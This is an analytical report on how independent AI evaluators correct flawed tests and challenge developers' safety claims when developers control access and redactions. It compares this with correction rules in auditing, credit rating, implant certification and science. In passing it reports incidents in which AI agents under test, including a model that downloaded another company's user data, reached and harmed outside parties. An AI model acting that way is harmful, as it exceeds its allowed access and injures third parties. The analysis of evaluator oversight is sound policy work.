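The incidents don't seem to have put investors off. Irregular was valued at about $450 million when it announced an $80 million funding round in September 2025. A year later, Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* reported that the company was seeking money at more than three times that valuation, in a round led by Thrive Capital and Greenoaks Capital. The terms were not final and Irregular did not comment. Investors might have offered even more without the incidents, but the higher valuation makes it difficult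 to argue that they punished the company for the error.

Demand for outside scrutiny has meanwhile grown. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that leaders of the major developers signed an accord at the White House committing them to use independent auditors. Anthropic has also chosen the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with access comparable to an employee's. Because the industry needs more evaluators, developers are unlikely to drop one over a fault that the evaluator has already fixed.

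No change to Irregular's insurance terms has been made public. In January, Brundage and colleagues urged governments to settle insurers' pending requests about excluding AI risks from their policies, so the terms of cover were uncertain even before the incidents came to light. No party has announced a fine or compensation. None of the companies answered when The Record asked whether the police had been in touch or victims were considering legal action.

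Outsiders suffered the most concrete losses, above all the company whose user data Opus 4.7 downloaded. Nobody has published what it cost that company or any other victim to investigate and clean up.

METR (2026) wrote on 31 August that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of AI agents hacking third parties. It promised more detail soon but does not appear to have published it. UK AISI promised to audit its past tests after its own incident. It is unclear how many other evaluators have checked their past tests, so the lack of further reports is not good evidence that the fault was unique to Irregular.

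### Penalties and a small pool of evaluators

The main argument against heavier penalties is that there are few evaluators, and a penalty large enough to close one would leave even fewer people to do the work. Irregular has about 50 employees and has tested models for four of the largest developers. When Anthropic gave METR researchers employee-level access in October, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*.

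Harsh penalties could also discourage disclosure. Irregular told OpenAI about the fault two days after hearing of it from Anthropic. A company that expected the news to ruin it would have had a strong reason to wait.

An evaluator has less reason to look for errors that do it no harm. A security lapse at METR illustrates this, although it was not an evaluation error. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that gave METR access to a developer's public models, and over three weeks they used credits worth about $600,000. The developer bore the cost, and METR was slow to notice. METR explains that there was no natural limit on spending because the developer had donated the credits, and that its own staff were used to heavy usage and odd error messages.

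METR then published an account of the lapse, hired a security lead and set up alerts for unusual use of its keys. It also paid a reward to an outside researcher who had found a separate flaw that exposed unpublished data. As far as is publicly known, nobody had penalised METR, so an evaluator that cares about its reputation may improve without punishment.

The shortage of evaluators also strengthens the case for some outside pressure on them. A developer with few alternatives can't easily threaten to switch, and when several developers rely on the same evaluator, one mistake can affect them all.

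A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows why penalties alone are a clumsy remedy. Suppose that it costs an evaluator $5,000 to verify the network before each round of tests, and that the check would find an open connection in one round out of 200. On average, the evaluator spends

$5,000 × 200 = $1,000,000

for each fault it finds. If it cares only about money, it will skip the check unless an undetected fault would cost it more than $1 million. If only half of such faults ever come to light, the penalty for each one discovered must exceed $2 million. That could destroy a small nonprofit, whereas a developer could simply require proof of the $5,000 check before handing over the model.

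Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for auditors who act in good faith, provided they follow established best practices. They also want a body to supervise auditors, modelled on the American regulator of accounting firms, with the power to revoke accreditation. An evaluator could then stay in business after an honest mistake if it had followed the rules, but could lose its right to work if it had skipped a required check. This seems better than ruinous penalties or none, though the direct evidence is thin. No evaluator is known to have left the field because of a penalty, and nobody has reported a repeat of Irregular's fault in the four months since its discovery.

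Anthropic's conditions are a partial, private version of this idea, since an evaluator must meet them before it can test unreleased models without cyber safeguards. Anthropic doesn't say who verifies compliance or what happens to an evaluator that breaks the rules. The conditions are mainly meant to keep models from harming outsiders. Checking that a task has a solution should also make scores more reliable, but the conditions don't require an evaluator that later discovers a fault to identify the affected published results.

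## Can an evaluator correct the record when the developer controls access and publication?

An evaluator that finds a mistake in its own test or in a developer's safety claim may need the developer's permission to tell the public. METR's work in the autumn of 2026 suggests that an evaluator with favorable terms can publicly contradict a developer, though it can't always show its evidence. Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker terms than METR. The terms that METR and Anthropic set out in October also don't appear to cover errors found after publication.

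### How a developer can delay or weaken a correction

Correcting a result often requires renewed access to the model. To replace the scores from its faulty environment, for example, Irregular would have to run the tests again, and the developer might no longer offer the same version. In that case, Irregular could retract the old scores but not supply new ones. Even during the original test, outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time, which can make their results less rigorous (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

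When the mistake is the developer's, an evaluator with poor access may never notice it. In its system card for Haiku 5.5, Anthropic reported that its models were improving 1.7 times as fast as before. METR later estimated 1.9 because it had data on models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The difference is small compared with METR's 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but nobody could have found it using only public models.

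Evaluators can also become cautious because they might lose access. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, says evaluators know that their privileged access "comes at a cost".

Payment adds to this pressure, since a contractor such as Irregular would have to tell a paying customer that its published claim is wrong. Even METR, which takes no fees, uses the companies' free tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A developer that cut METR off could also set back work unrelated to the dispute. METR could probably withstand this better than most evaluators, because it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. That would pay for a lot of ordinary usage, but it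 wouldn't buy access to an unreleased model. METR also promises to disclose in its assessments any conflicts of interest it can't resolve, but telling readers about its dependence doesn't reduce it.

Confidentiality terms restrict what a correction can contain. Reuters saw a contract under which an evaluator may not publish confidential information without the developer's consent. A correction has to explain what was wrong, but the faulty setting or misdescribed training method may itself be confidential.

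Secrecy can also keep an evaluator from noticing its own errors. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed. METR's team inside Anthropic doesn't share its work even with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it leaves fewer people to check the team's reasoning.

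Reuters reports that the parties have also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. That would reduce the risk of leaks to a rival, but an evaluator that works with several developers can recognise a fault they share, as Irregular did after Anthropic told it about the open connection.

Redaction rights let the developer remove text, and a veto lets it stop the whole publication. A developer will readily approve a correction that makes its model look safer, but may hesitate over one that makes it look more dangerous. Suppose an evaluator finds six published errors that make a model look too dangerous and six that make it look too safe. If the developer blocks two corrections of the second kind, the ten published corrections may all be accurate, but the two remaining errors both make the model look too safe.

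### The veto that Anthropic did not use

Anthropic could have blocked the review that METR published on 20 October, or redacted any part of it, as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, though they made minor changes to the wording and methodology after Anthropic commented on the draft. Developers can evidently improve a review by commenting on it, which doesn't require a veto.

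The unused veto is weak evidence that the reviewers were independent. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report and describe their review as relatively lightweight, so they had little chance of finding something Anthropic would want to suppress. Outsiders also can't count vetoes, because they might never learn that a blocked review existed. Jurkovic and colleagues started work before Anthropic announced its new terms for evaluators, and they expect different terms in future.

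### METR's November conclusions and the missing evidence

METR had far more access for the assessment it published on 5 November. From 12 August to 29 October, its staff studied internal data and interviewed employees to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but this estimate was also very uncertain.

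Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk, and could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR provided a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been redacted. It conceded that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

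The redactions also make it harder to correct the assessment later. METR saw no evidence of major obstacles that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the work, and Infobae reports that METR was not confident in this conclusion. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of those obstacles. Readers therefore can't check the conclusion, and if it is wrong, probably only METR or Anthropic could discover the mistake. By contrast, when METR found the error in its time-horizon formula, it could publish the correction without asking anyone.

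Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR.

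The roadmap argument is serious because the harm would fall on the public. Commercial sensitivity is a much weaker reason to withhold evidence about a severe risk, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public when it made these decisions. Readers can't tell how much evidence Anthropic removed for each reason. Labeling each redaction with its reason would help, although both reasons will often apply to the same sentence.

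### Did METR correct the August risk report?

METR published a second document on 5 November, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for a dramatic acceleration of progress through AI. KSL reports that METR also said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

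Anthropic concluded in the August report that progress fell short of "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates", according to the LessWrong post *AI hallucinating misleading information*. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that the company had updated this threshold since its previous risk report, so both METR and Anthropic were applying a fairly new definition. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but commented separately on her colleagues' findings, went further than the review, writing in a comment quoted by thezvi that the threshold seemed to her to have been crossed already.

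Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The threshold covers expected as well as observed acceleration, so Anthropic could declare it met without accepting METR's view of the July models.

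The filing therefore updates Anthropic's position but doesn't correct the August report. Correcting it would mean stating whether the earlier conclusion was wrong and, if so, why. METR may not have caused the change. McCandlish had already promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood against its safety policy, and the company may have been reconsidering the question for some time. Still, METR recorded a contrary judgement under a contract that let Anthropic redact the evidence, so a redaction right does not necessarily prevent an evaluator from challenging a safety claim.

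However, METR's judgement about the models of 15 July did not reach the public until 113 days later. By METR's estimate, Anthropic would have been progressing about twice as fast as before during that time. Much of the delay may have been unavoidable, since the assessment drew on 11 weeks of work inside the company. But readers of the August report had no outside assessment of this conclusion until November, when Anthropic had newer models.

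An earlier review came closer to producing a correction. On 8 May, METR (2026) published its review of the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, and it published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated the changes. METR would review the revised report again if it contained anything else that materially affected METR's opinion. This gave METR a role after publication, though it still depended on Anthropic to make the revision.

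### The terms that METR and Anthropic set out in October

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI called for "editorial independence" a few days later. But as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters. One of those people said that by 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

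Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with decided on their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice is to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

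METR published its proposed terms on 14 October. It wants developers to allow timely publication and private interviews with staff, and to let evaluators disclose redactions and limits on their access. Private interviews could be especially useful for finding a developer's errors, because an employee may be unwilling to contradict a published safety claim in front of a manager.

Anthropic's "An update on independent evaluators" followed a day later. Reuters' "Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push" describes three levels of access. At the lowest level, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. At the middle level, they receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still require redactions, but evaluators may challenge them in public. At the highest level, METR has similar publication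 rights and access close to an employee's. Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture remain off limits. Clubic adds that Anthropic may redact only within narrow categories set in advance.

These terms are considerably better for METR than its previous ones. The heavy redactions of 5 November don't show how well the new terms will work, because McCandlish said that assessment began earlier and was separate from the new programme. The first real test will come when the embedded team wants to publish something that Anthropic considers embarrassing and confidential.

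The terms differ sharply between evaluators. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at the lowest level while it reviews the August risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. If it found a serious error, it would need Anthropic's approval to report it. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the review. That prospect gives SecureBio a reason to avoid a dispute during the review, although it may be reasonable for a company to want some experience with a new evaluator before trusting it with secrets.

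Anthropic expects its evaluators to have no shares in the company and no financial or operational dependence on it, according to Clubic. METR meets this standard only in part, because it uses free tokens from developers in its daily work. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. One difference is that a bank can't choose its examiner or end the examination.

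As reported, neither METR's proposal nor Anthropic's update deals with corrections after publication. Some of the terms would help anyway. If Anthropic has no veto over METR's findings on risk, it presumably has none over a later notice that one of those findings was wrong. But several questions remain open:

- Does the evaluator keep its access, or at least its data, long enough to investigate a suspected error?
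- Can the developer redact a correction as freely as it redacted the original?
- Must a developer that cited a faulty result in a system card amend the card once the evaluator withdraws the result?
- Can an evaluator that needed approval for its report publish a correction without asking again?

The last question matters most for evaluators at the lowest level. A contract could let them announce at any time that they no longer stand behind a published result, even if they needed the developer's approval before explaining why. The notice need not reveal any secrets, and it would prevent the developer from relying indefinitely on a result its own evaluator had disowned.

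### Was the investigation at OpenAI independent?

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face breach at OpenAI. Their work could be criticized as not independent because OpenAI controlled which transcripts they saw and redacted non-public information from their report. They also edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback.

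The investigators acknowledged much of this. According to Reuters, they said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, stood by their findings and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. But they also worried that a harsh experience might deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and admitted that this concern had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

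That admission is more troubling than the redactions, because readers can allow for a redaction they know about but can't tell which sentences the authors softened to keep developers cooperative. Such pressure mostly favours the developer. The findings aren't necessarily wrong, and the authors deserve credit for disclosing a motive that nobody could have proved from outside.

The investigators pressed OpenAI on the evidence. They had planned to spend two days at the company but spent six, over three visits. OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only at the last visit, after the investigators had pointed out gaps. If they had left on schedule, they would have based their report on incomplete records and might never have learned that it needed correcting. Their judgement therefore seems to have been reasonably independent, but they depended on OpenAI for access to the evidence.

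For each case, the table compares the developer's power over the text with how it used that power. It includes METR's June test of GPT-5.6 Sol, described earlier.

| Work | Developer's power over the text | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's approval required | Approved it |
| METR's review of 20 October | Veto, and redaction of any part | Commented but redacted nothing |
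| METR's assessment of 5 November | Redaction of non-public information | Redacted most of the most useful evidence |
| METR and Redwood's investigation at OpenAI | Redaction of non-public information | Redacted some of it and commented on the draft |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Redaction in narrow categories | Not yet known |
| SecureBio's current review | Anthropic's approval required | Not yet known |

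Anthropic had more formal power over the October review than over the November assessment, but it interfered much less in the review. This is probably because the October reviewers had seen only the risk report, while the November team had seen training data and unreleased results. Evaluators with more access can find more errors, but they also hold more material that the developer wants to keep secret.

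### Remedies outside the developer's control

In September, outside evaluators published a letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation as minimum conditions. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Contracts about redaction don't stop a developer from punishing an unwelcome correction by not inviting the evaluator back. Protection from retaliation would address that pressure, but it would be hard to enforce because a developer can nearly always give another reason for choosing someone else. The White House accord doesn't help here because it doesn't specify how independent evaluation should work.

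Brundage and colleagues proposed a supervisory body with power over auditors' accreditation. It could reduce this dependence if developers had to use accredited auditors and had to give the body a reason for dismissing one. It could also settle disputes over redactions. At present METR can say publicly that Anthropic has redacted too much, but it can't reveal what is missing, so readers can't judge who is right.

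An evaluator in that position needs someone outside the company who is allowed to read the disputed passage and decide whether the public, or at least the government, should see it. CAISI is one option because it already does classified work with developers. CAISI might still keep the passage secret, but the developer would no longer be the only one judging whether its redactions are justified.

Evaluators can also gain some independence by reviewing several developers together. METR worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It says the companies allowed more editorial independence than in earlier evaluations. If one developer withdrew from such a review, people would notice, and METR would lose access to only one of the four. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

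All of these remedies assume that developers act on what evaluators tell them, which they sometimes do. In October 2025, METR published its recommendations on OpenAI's tests of its gpt-oss models, along with OpenAI's follow-up. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company discovered the fourth cybersecurity incident while gathering transcripts for METR's investigation, so preparing for outside review exposed an error in its earlier account. But these examples come from what METR and the developers chose to publish, and outsiders can't tell how often developers ignore private warnings.

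## How do auditing, credit rating, product certification and science correct a flawed assessment?

Auditors, credit rating agencies, product certifiers and scientific journals all make judgements that support other people's public claims, and all are sometimes wrong. The company under assessment usually pays the auditor, rating agency or certifier, just as Irregular's customers pay Irregular. These fields have much clearer rules on correction than AI evaluation has. For example, an auditor who discovers a serious error in an American listed company's accounts may have to warn the regulator even if the company objects, whereas SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish its findings. But the rules in these fields have often worked slowly or failed.

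### Auditing

A company writes its own accounts, and an outside auditor gives an opinion on whether they fairly follow accounting principles. This resembles a developer writing a risk report and an evaluator reviewing it. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of listed companies. The PCAOB's *AS 2905* applies when an auditor learns of facts that already existed at the date of its report and might have changed it. The auditor then has to go through several steps:

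1. **Investigate.** The auditor finds out, as soon as practicable, whether the information is reliable and whether the facts existed at the date of the report. It discusses the matter with the client and asks for cooperation.
2. **Decide whether readers need to know.** They do if the facts would have affected the report and if people who would care about them are still relying on the accounts, or are likely to.
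3. **Tell the client to inform those readers.** If the effect is quickly clear, the client issues revised accounts and explains the change. If the next accounts are about to appear, the revision can go there. If the investigation will take a long time, the client tells readers at once to stop relying on the old accounts and revises them later.
4. **Check that the client has done so.**
5. **Go around the client if it refuses.** The auditor informs every member of the board. Unless its lawyer advises otherwise, it then tells the client to stop attaching the report to the accounts, and tells regulators and known readers to stop relying on it. Auditors rarely know a company's shareholders by name, so the regulator is usually the only practical route to the public.

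The auditor's notice should be precise and factual, and should not comment on anyone's conduct or motives. If the client has blocked the investigation, the auditor need not give details. It can say that the client would not help check information the auditor received, and that the audit report is unreliable if that information is true. An AI evaluator that disowns a result could use similar wording.

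After they sign, auditors must act only when new information reaches them, and they need not keep looking for errors. Under a similar rule, an AI evaluator would arguably not have had to search its old transcripts in July 2026 merely because OpenAI had reported an unrelated breach. The standard does not end this duty when a client dismisses its auditor, a situation the PCAOB addresses separately in *AI 22* ("AI" here means "auditing interpretation").

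Sometimes an auditor discovers a fault in its own work but doesn't know whether the accounts are wrong. The current version of the PCAOB's *AS 2901* covers an auditor who realises that it left out a necessary procedure, although nothing suggests a mistake in the accounts. The new version, which takes effect on 15 December 2026, covers deficiencies in an audit unless it is probable that nobody relies on the report. If the report is in the client's latest required filing, that is normally evidence that people rely on it. Irregular's customers were in a similar position in July, when they knew that a test environment was faulty but not whether any score was wrong.

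A company that decides its past accounts should no longer be relied upon must itself report this under Item 4.02 of Form 8-K, according to guidance from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2008). Companies use this form for urgent news and normally have four business days to file it. They must file even if they don't yet have the right numbers, and a mention in the next quarterly report is not enough. Item 4.02 also covers a warning from the auditor, though SEC staff accept a single filing if the company has already reported the same conclusion.

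Some companies may avoid the notice by deciding that an error is too small to need one. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Chung and Cohen (2019) point out that no clear guidelines establish which errors destroy reliance, and describe concerns about "stealth restatements" made through less visible channels. Anthropic's 2025 correction was a little like this, since it first appeared only in an addendum for a later model.

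An auditor can also withdraw a report on accounts that turn out to be sound. In April 2013, KPMG withdrew its reports on several years of accounts at Herbalife and Skechers because the partner in charge had passed inside information to a friend, which meant the firm no longer counted as independent. KPMG did not suggest that the accounts were wrong. Herbalife hired another firm to re-audit the same years and announced in December that the new audit had led to no material changes.

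### Credit rating

An SEC report of investigation (2010) describes how Moody's Investors Service chose not to correct an error early in 2007. In 2006, Moody's had built a model to rate a new kind of complex debt, constant proportion debt obligations (CPDOs). A CPDO sells a form of insurance on corporate debt, takes on extra risk through leverage, and promises investors about two percentage points more than a nearly risk-free rate. Moody's gave the first CPDO notes its top rating, Aaa, and had rated the notes of twelve issuers by the end of 2006.

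In January 2007, a Moody's analyst investigated why an investment bank's model gave different results from Moody's own. The analyst found a coding error in Moody's model that had raised its output by 1.5 to 3.5 notches, the steps of the rating scale, for eleven of the twelve issuers. The affected notes had a face value of just under $1 billion.

A committee of senior staff in Europe had to decide what to do. On 24 January, one member wrote in an email that the risk to Moody's reputation was so great that he or she would rather minimise the effect on ratings than allow "the possibility of a hint that the model has a bug". Moody's fixed the code on 12 February but did not change the ratings. On 27 April, the committee voted against downgrades. The notes were performing well, so the members saw no way to justify a downgrade without announcing the error. They also worried about bad press, vindicating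 a competitor that had criticised the ratings, and the effect on investors who had relied on the ratings.

The investors the committee worried about were the ones who most needed the information. The committee's reasoning also violated Moody's own principles, in which the company promised not to hold back a rating change because of its effect on Moody's, an issuer or an investor. Moody's included this promise in its application for SEC registration two months after the vote. The executive who certified the application did not know what the committee had done.

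In January 2008, the committee began to downgrade the notes, citing recent market conditions and not mentioning the error. The ratings were now more accurate, but investors still had a false explanation for the change. The *Financial Times* revealed the error on 20 May 2008, more than 15 months after Moody's had fixed the code. Moody's then investigated, admitted on 1 July that some committee members had considered inappropriate factors, and dismissed three managers.

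The SEC did not bring a fraud case because it was unsure whether American courts had jurisdiction. The committee had met in France and Britain, and banks had sold the notes in Europe. The SEC instead published its findings as a warning to other rating agencies. By then Congress had extended the courts' jurisdiction to cover such conduct and required rating agencies to maintain effective internal controls over their methods, with oversight by their boards.

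Since 2013, the EU regulation on credit rating agencies has required an agency that becomes aware of an error in its methods, or in how it applied them, to immediately notify the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) and all affected rated entities. The agency must explain the effect on its ratings and correct the method. If the error affected any ratings, the agency must also publish the error on its website. Under this rule, Moody's could not lawfully have fixed the code in February without disclosing the error.

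### Product certification

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants that TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, had approved for sale in Europe. TÜV was a notified body, an organisation that EU states authorise to check whether medical devices meet European requirements. It approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and the implants' design in 2004. From late 2002, PIP secretly filled many implants with a cheaper, unapproved silicone gel. French health inspectors discovered this in March 2010. TÜV Rheinland says in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) that it suspended its certificates as soon as the fraud came to light.

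So TÜV corrected its assessment quickly once it knew, and the courts have mainly had to decide whether it should have known earlier. TÜV argues that PIP deceived it as well, which the French criminal courts accepted, and that its job was to check the manufacturer's procedures, not to test finished implants. The EU's highest court gave it some support. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) held that a notified body such as TÜV has no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or look through a manufacturer's business records. But if there is evidence that a device may not comply, the notified body must take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court left the question of when a certifier owes patients compensation to national law.

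PIP's purchasing records contained evidence of the fraud. France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation (2023), explained that PIP bought none of the approved gel in 2004 but made about 20,000 implants that should have contained it. PIP had deleted its purchases of the unapproved gel from the database but had not falsified the figures for the approved one. TÜV's auditors acknowledged that they had checked the purchasing department. An unannounced visit would also have exposed the fraud, because PIP's employees hid the unapproved gel only when they knew an audit was coming. The court upheld the finding that TÜV had failed in its duty of vigilance.

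TÜV objected that to notice a shortage, auditors would have to pick out one gel among many raw materials, calculate how much production required and allow for stock, which they would do only if they already suspected something. This is a fair point about a modest shortfall, but it is less convincing for a year in which PIP bought no approved gel. Irregular and Anthropic face a similar criticism for not reading their transcripts closely enough.

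Courts have ruled both for and against TÜV in more than a decade of litigation. A court in Toulon found TÜV liable in 2013, but an appeal court cleared it in July 2015, and hundreds of women faced having to repay their compensation, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015). The Cour de cassation later overturned that ruling. In February 2021 the same appeal court, hearing other claims, held TÜV responsible. The court admitted claims from 13,456 women and confirmed provisional payments of €3,000 each for anxiety, according to the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021). It rejected the claims of 6,205 others because their documents did not prove they had received the certified model.

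In 2023, the Cour de cassation upheld the finding of breach against TÜV but cancelled the part of the ruling on damages, because the appeal court had blamed TÜV for certified implants from April 2001 onwards. The fraud began in late 2002, and TÜV should have spotted the anomaly at an audit in November 2004. The case went to another appeal court, in Lyon. In two rulings in 2024, courts also accepted that the certifier could be liable, according to Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025) in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*. On 29 January 2026, nearly 16 years after the fraud was discovered, the Toulon court ordered TÜV to pay final compensation of €6,000 to €47,000 each to 371 women, EFE reports. Their lawyer expects more such rulings over the next two years.

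The dispute over dates matters because a court can't decide which implants a certifier is responsible for without knowing when the certifier should have noticed the problem. Similarly, readers can't tell which AI system cards rely on Irregular's faulty environment unless Irregular says when the fault began and ended.

### Science

Scientific journals have a more graduated set of notices than the other trades. Many follow guidance from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE). Under COPE's *Retraction Guidelines* (2019), an editor issues a correction if the main findings remain reliable and a notice can deal with the error, and retracts work that is so flawed or misleading that readers should not rely on it.

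An expression of concern falls between a correction and a retraction, and COPE issued separate guidance for it in August 2025. Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* explains that editors should use it when concerns are credible and serious enough to alert readers but there is too little information to choose between the two. COPE also recommends one when an investigation is likely to take several months. The editor may later issue a correction or retraction, or find that no change is needed. If nobody can resolve the concern, the notice can stay in place permanently.

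COPE tells editors to retract as soon as possible once they are convinced that a paper is unreliable, even if the authors don't cooperate or their university is still investigating. Retraction notices should be free to read and should refer to any relevant outside investigations. They may credit the person who raised the problem, with that person's permission. When a journal retracts many papers because of organised manipulation, editors should state in each notice that the paper belongs to an affected group.

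Andrew Grey, a researcher in Auckland who has exposed many unreliable papers, told Retraction Watch that "as soon as possible" is too vague and that journals should publish a notice within a few weeks of deciding to retract. COPE's chair, Nancy Chescheir, replied that the time needed to reach a decision varies too much for a fixed limit. But Grey's deadline would start only after the decision. Chescheir also acknowledged that some notices state only that the paper has been retracted.

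One retraction can lead to others. In 2008, the Nobel laureate Linda Buck retracted a 2001 paper on the sense of smell after her laboratory failed to reproduce its findings. Her group then tried to reproduce later work by the same first author, and she retracted two more papers in 2010. An evaluator who finds one faulty test has reason to check others made by the same people or with the same tools.

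### Does admitting an error cost less?

Moody's committee assumed that an admission would be expensive. Evidence from accounting lends some support to that assumption. Palmrose, Richardson and Scholz (2004), in *Determinants of market reactions to restatement announcements*, studied 403 announcements between 1995 and 1999 that companies would restate their accounts. Over a two-day window, the companies' shares lost about 9% on average relative to their expected performance. The losses were larger when the restatement involved fraud, affected more accounts or reduced reported income.

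This measures more than lost reputation, since investors who learn that profits were lower than reported would pay less for the shares even if they trusted the management as much as before. The study also measures the company's loss, not its auditor's, so the closest comparison is a developer that corrects a system card. A study published by the US Treasury found that the average market reaction to restatements stayed negative from 1997 to 2006 but became notably smaller from 2001, as restatements grew more common. Investors may have become used to them, or companies may have started restating for less serious errors.

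The evidence from science is more encouraging for evaluators. In *The Retraction Penalty*, Lu, Jin and colleagues (2013) used a large citation database to study what happens to citations of a scientist's earlier papers after a retraction. They started with 667 retracted papers whose authors had only one retraction, and tracked 45,039 earlier, unretracted papers by 1,737 of those authors. They matched each earlier paper with papers from the same field and year that had followed a similar citation path until the retraction, then compared their citations after it.

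When someone other than the authors had reported the problem, citations to each earlier paper fell by an average of 6.9% a year relative to the matched papers. The loss grew from 4.7% in the first two years to 12.5% after five years or more. When the authors had reported the error themselves, Lu and colleagues found no statistically significant loss. The retracted papers themselves lost 86.2% of their annual citations after five years if the authors had reported the error and 81.5% if they had not.

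The average scientist in the sample had 25.9 earlier papers, so small losses add up. After a retraction that the authors did not initiate, each earlier paper lost 0.091 citations a year, which comes to

0.091 × 25.9 = 2.36 citations a year.

The average retracted paper lost 2.88, so a scientist's other work lost almost as much as the faulty paper did.

However, self-reporting may not be what protected the authors. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that self-reported errors may be more innocent or easier to explain, and scientists who have committed fraud rarely admit it. Only 21.9% of the retractions in the database were self-reported. The study therefore doesn't show how much a particular admission would protect an evaluator. But it weakens the claim that any admission ruins the person who makes it. So does METR's experience, since METR disclosed its own formula error in March 2026 and still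 received closer access to Anthropic in October.

Even a clear retraction doesn't reach everyone. *Self-correction in science* reports that retraction cuts a paper's citations by more than half, but retracted papers still receive about two a year. Lu and colleagues review earlier studies suggesting that at least half of the citations made after retraction still accept the original claims. If scientists keep relying on retracted work even though they are supposed to check their references, people who read about an AI model in the news are unlikely to be better at noticing a correction.

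### What carries over to AI evaluation

Early warnings would be the easiest practice to adopt. A company filing under Item 4.02 and an editor issuing an expression of concern can both warn readers before anyone knows the right answer. In August 2026, Irregular could have named the tests in doubt while its audit continued, as journals do when they mark each paper in an affected group. Doing so would not have required a new law or licence, although Irregular's contracts might have required its customers' consent.

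Moody's case also suggests that the people responsible for a faulty assessment should not decide alone whether to disclose the error. A large rating agency can give that decision to another department, but a small evaluator might need to agree in advance on an outsider who will decide.

The auditor's power to bypass its client would be more valuable but is much harder to copy. A developer could grant part of it by contract, but an auditor can warn the SEC, which has authority over the company and can make sure that investors hear about the problem. CAISI works with developers largely through agreements, and there is no obvious authority for most other evaluators to warn.

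| | Auditing | Credit rating | Product certification | Science | AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard for the judgement | Accounting principles and audit standards | The agency's published methods | EU requirements for the product | Norms of each field | Evaluators' own methods and voluntary standards such as AEF-1 |
| Licence | Registration with the PCAOB | Registration with the SEC or ESMA | Authorisation by an EU state | None | None |
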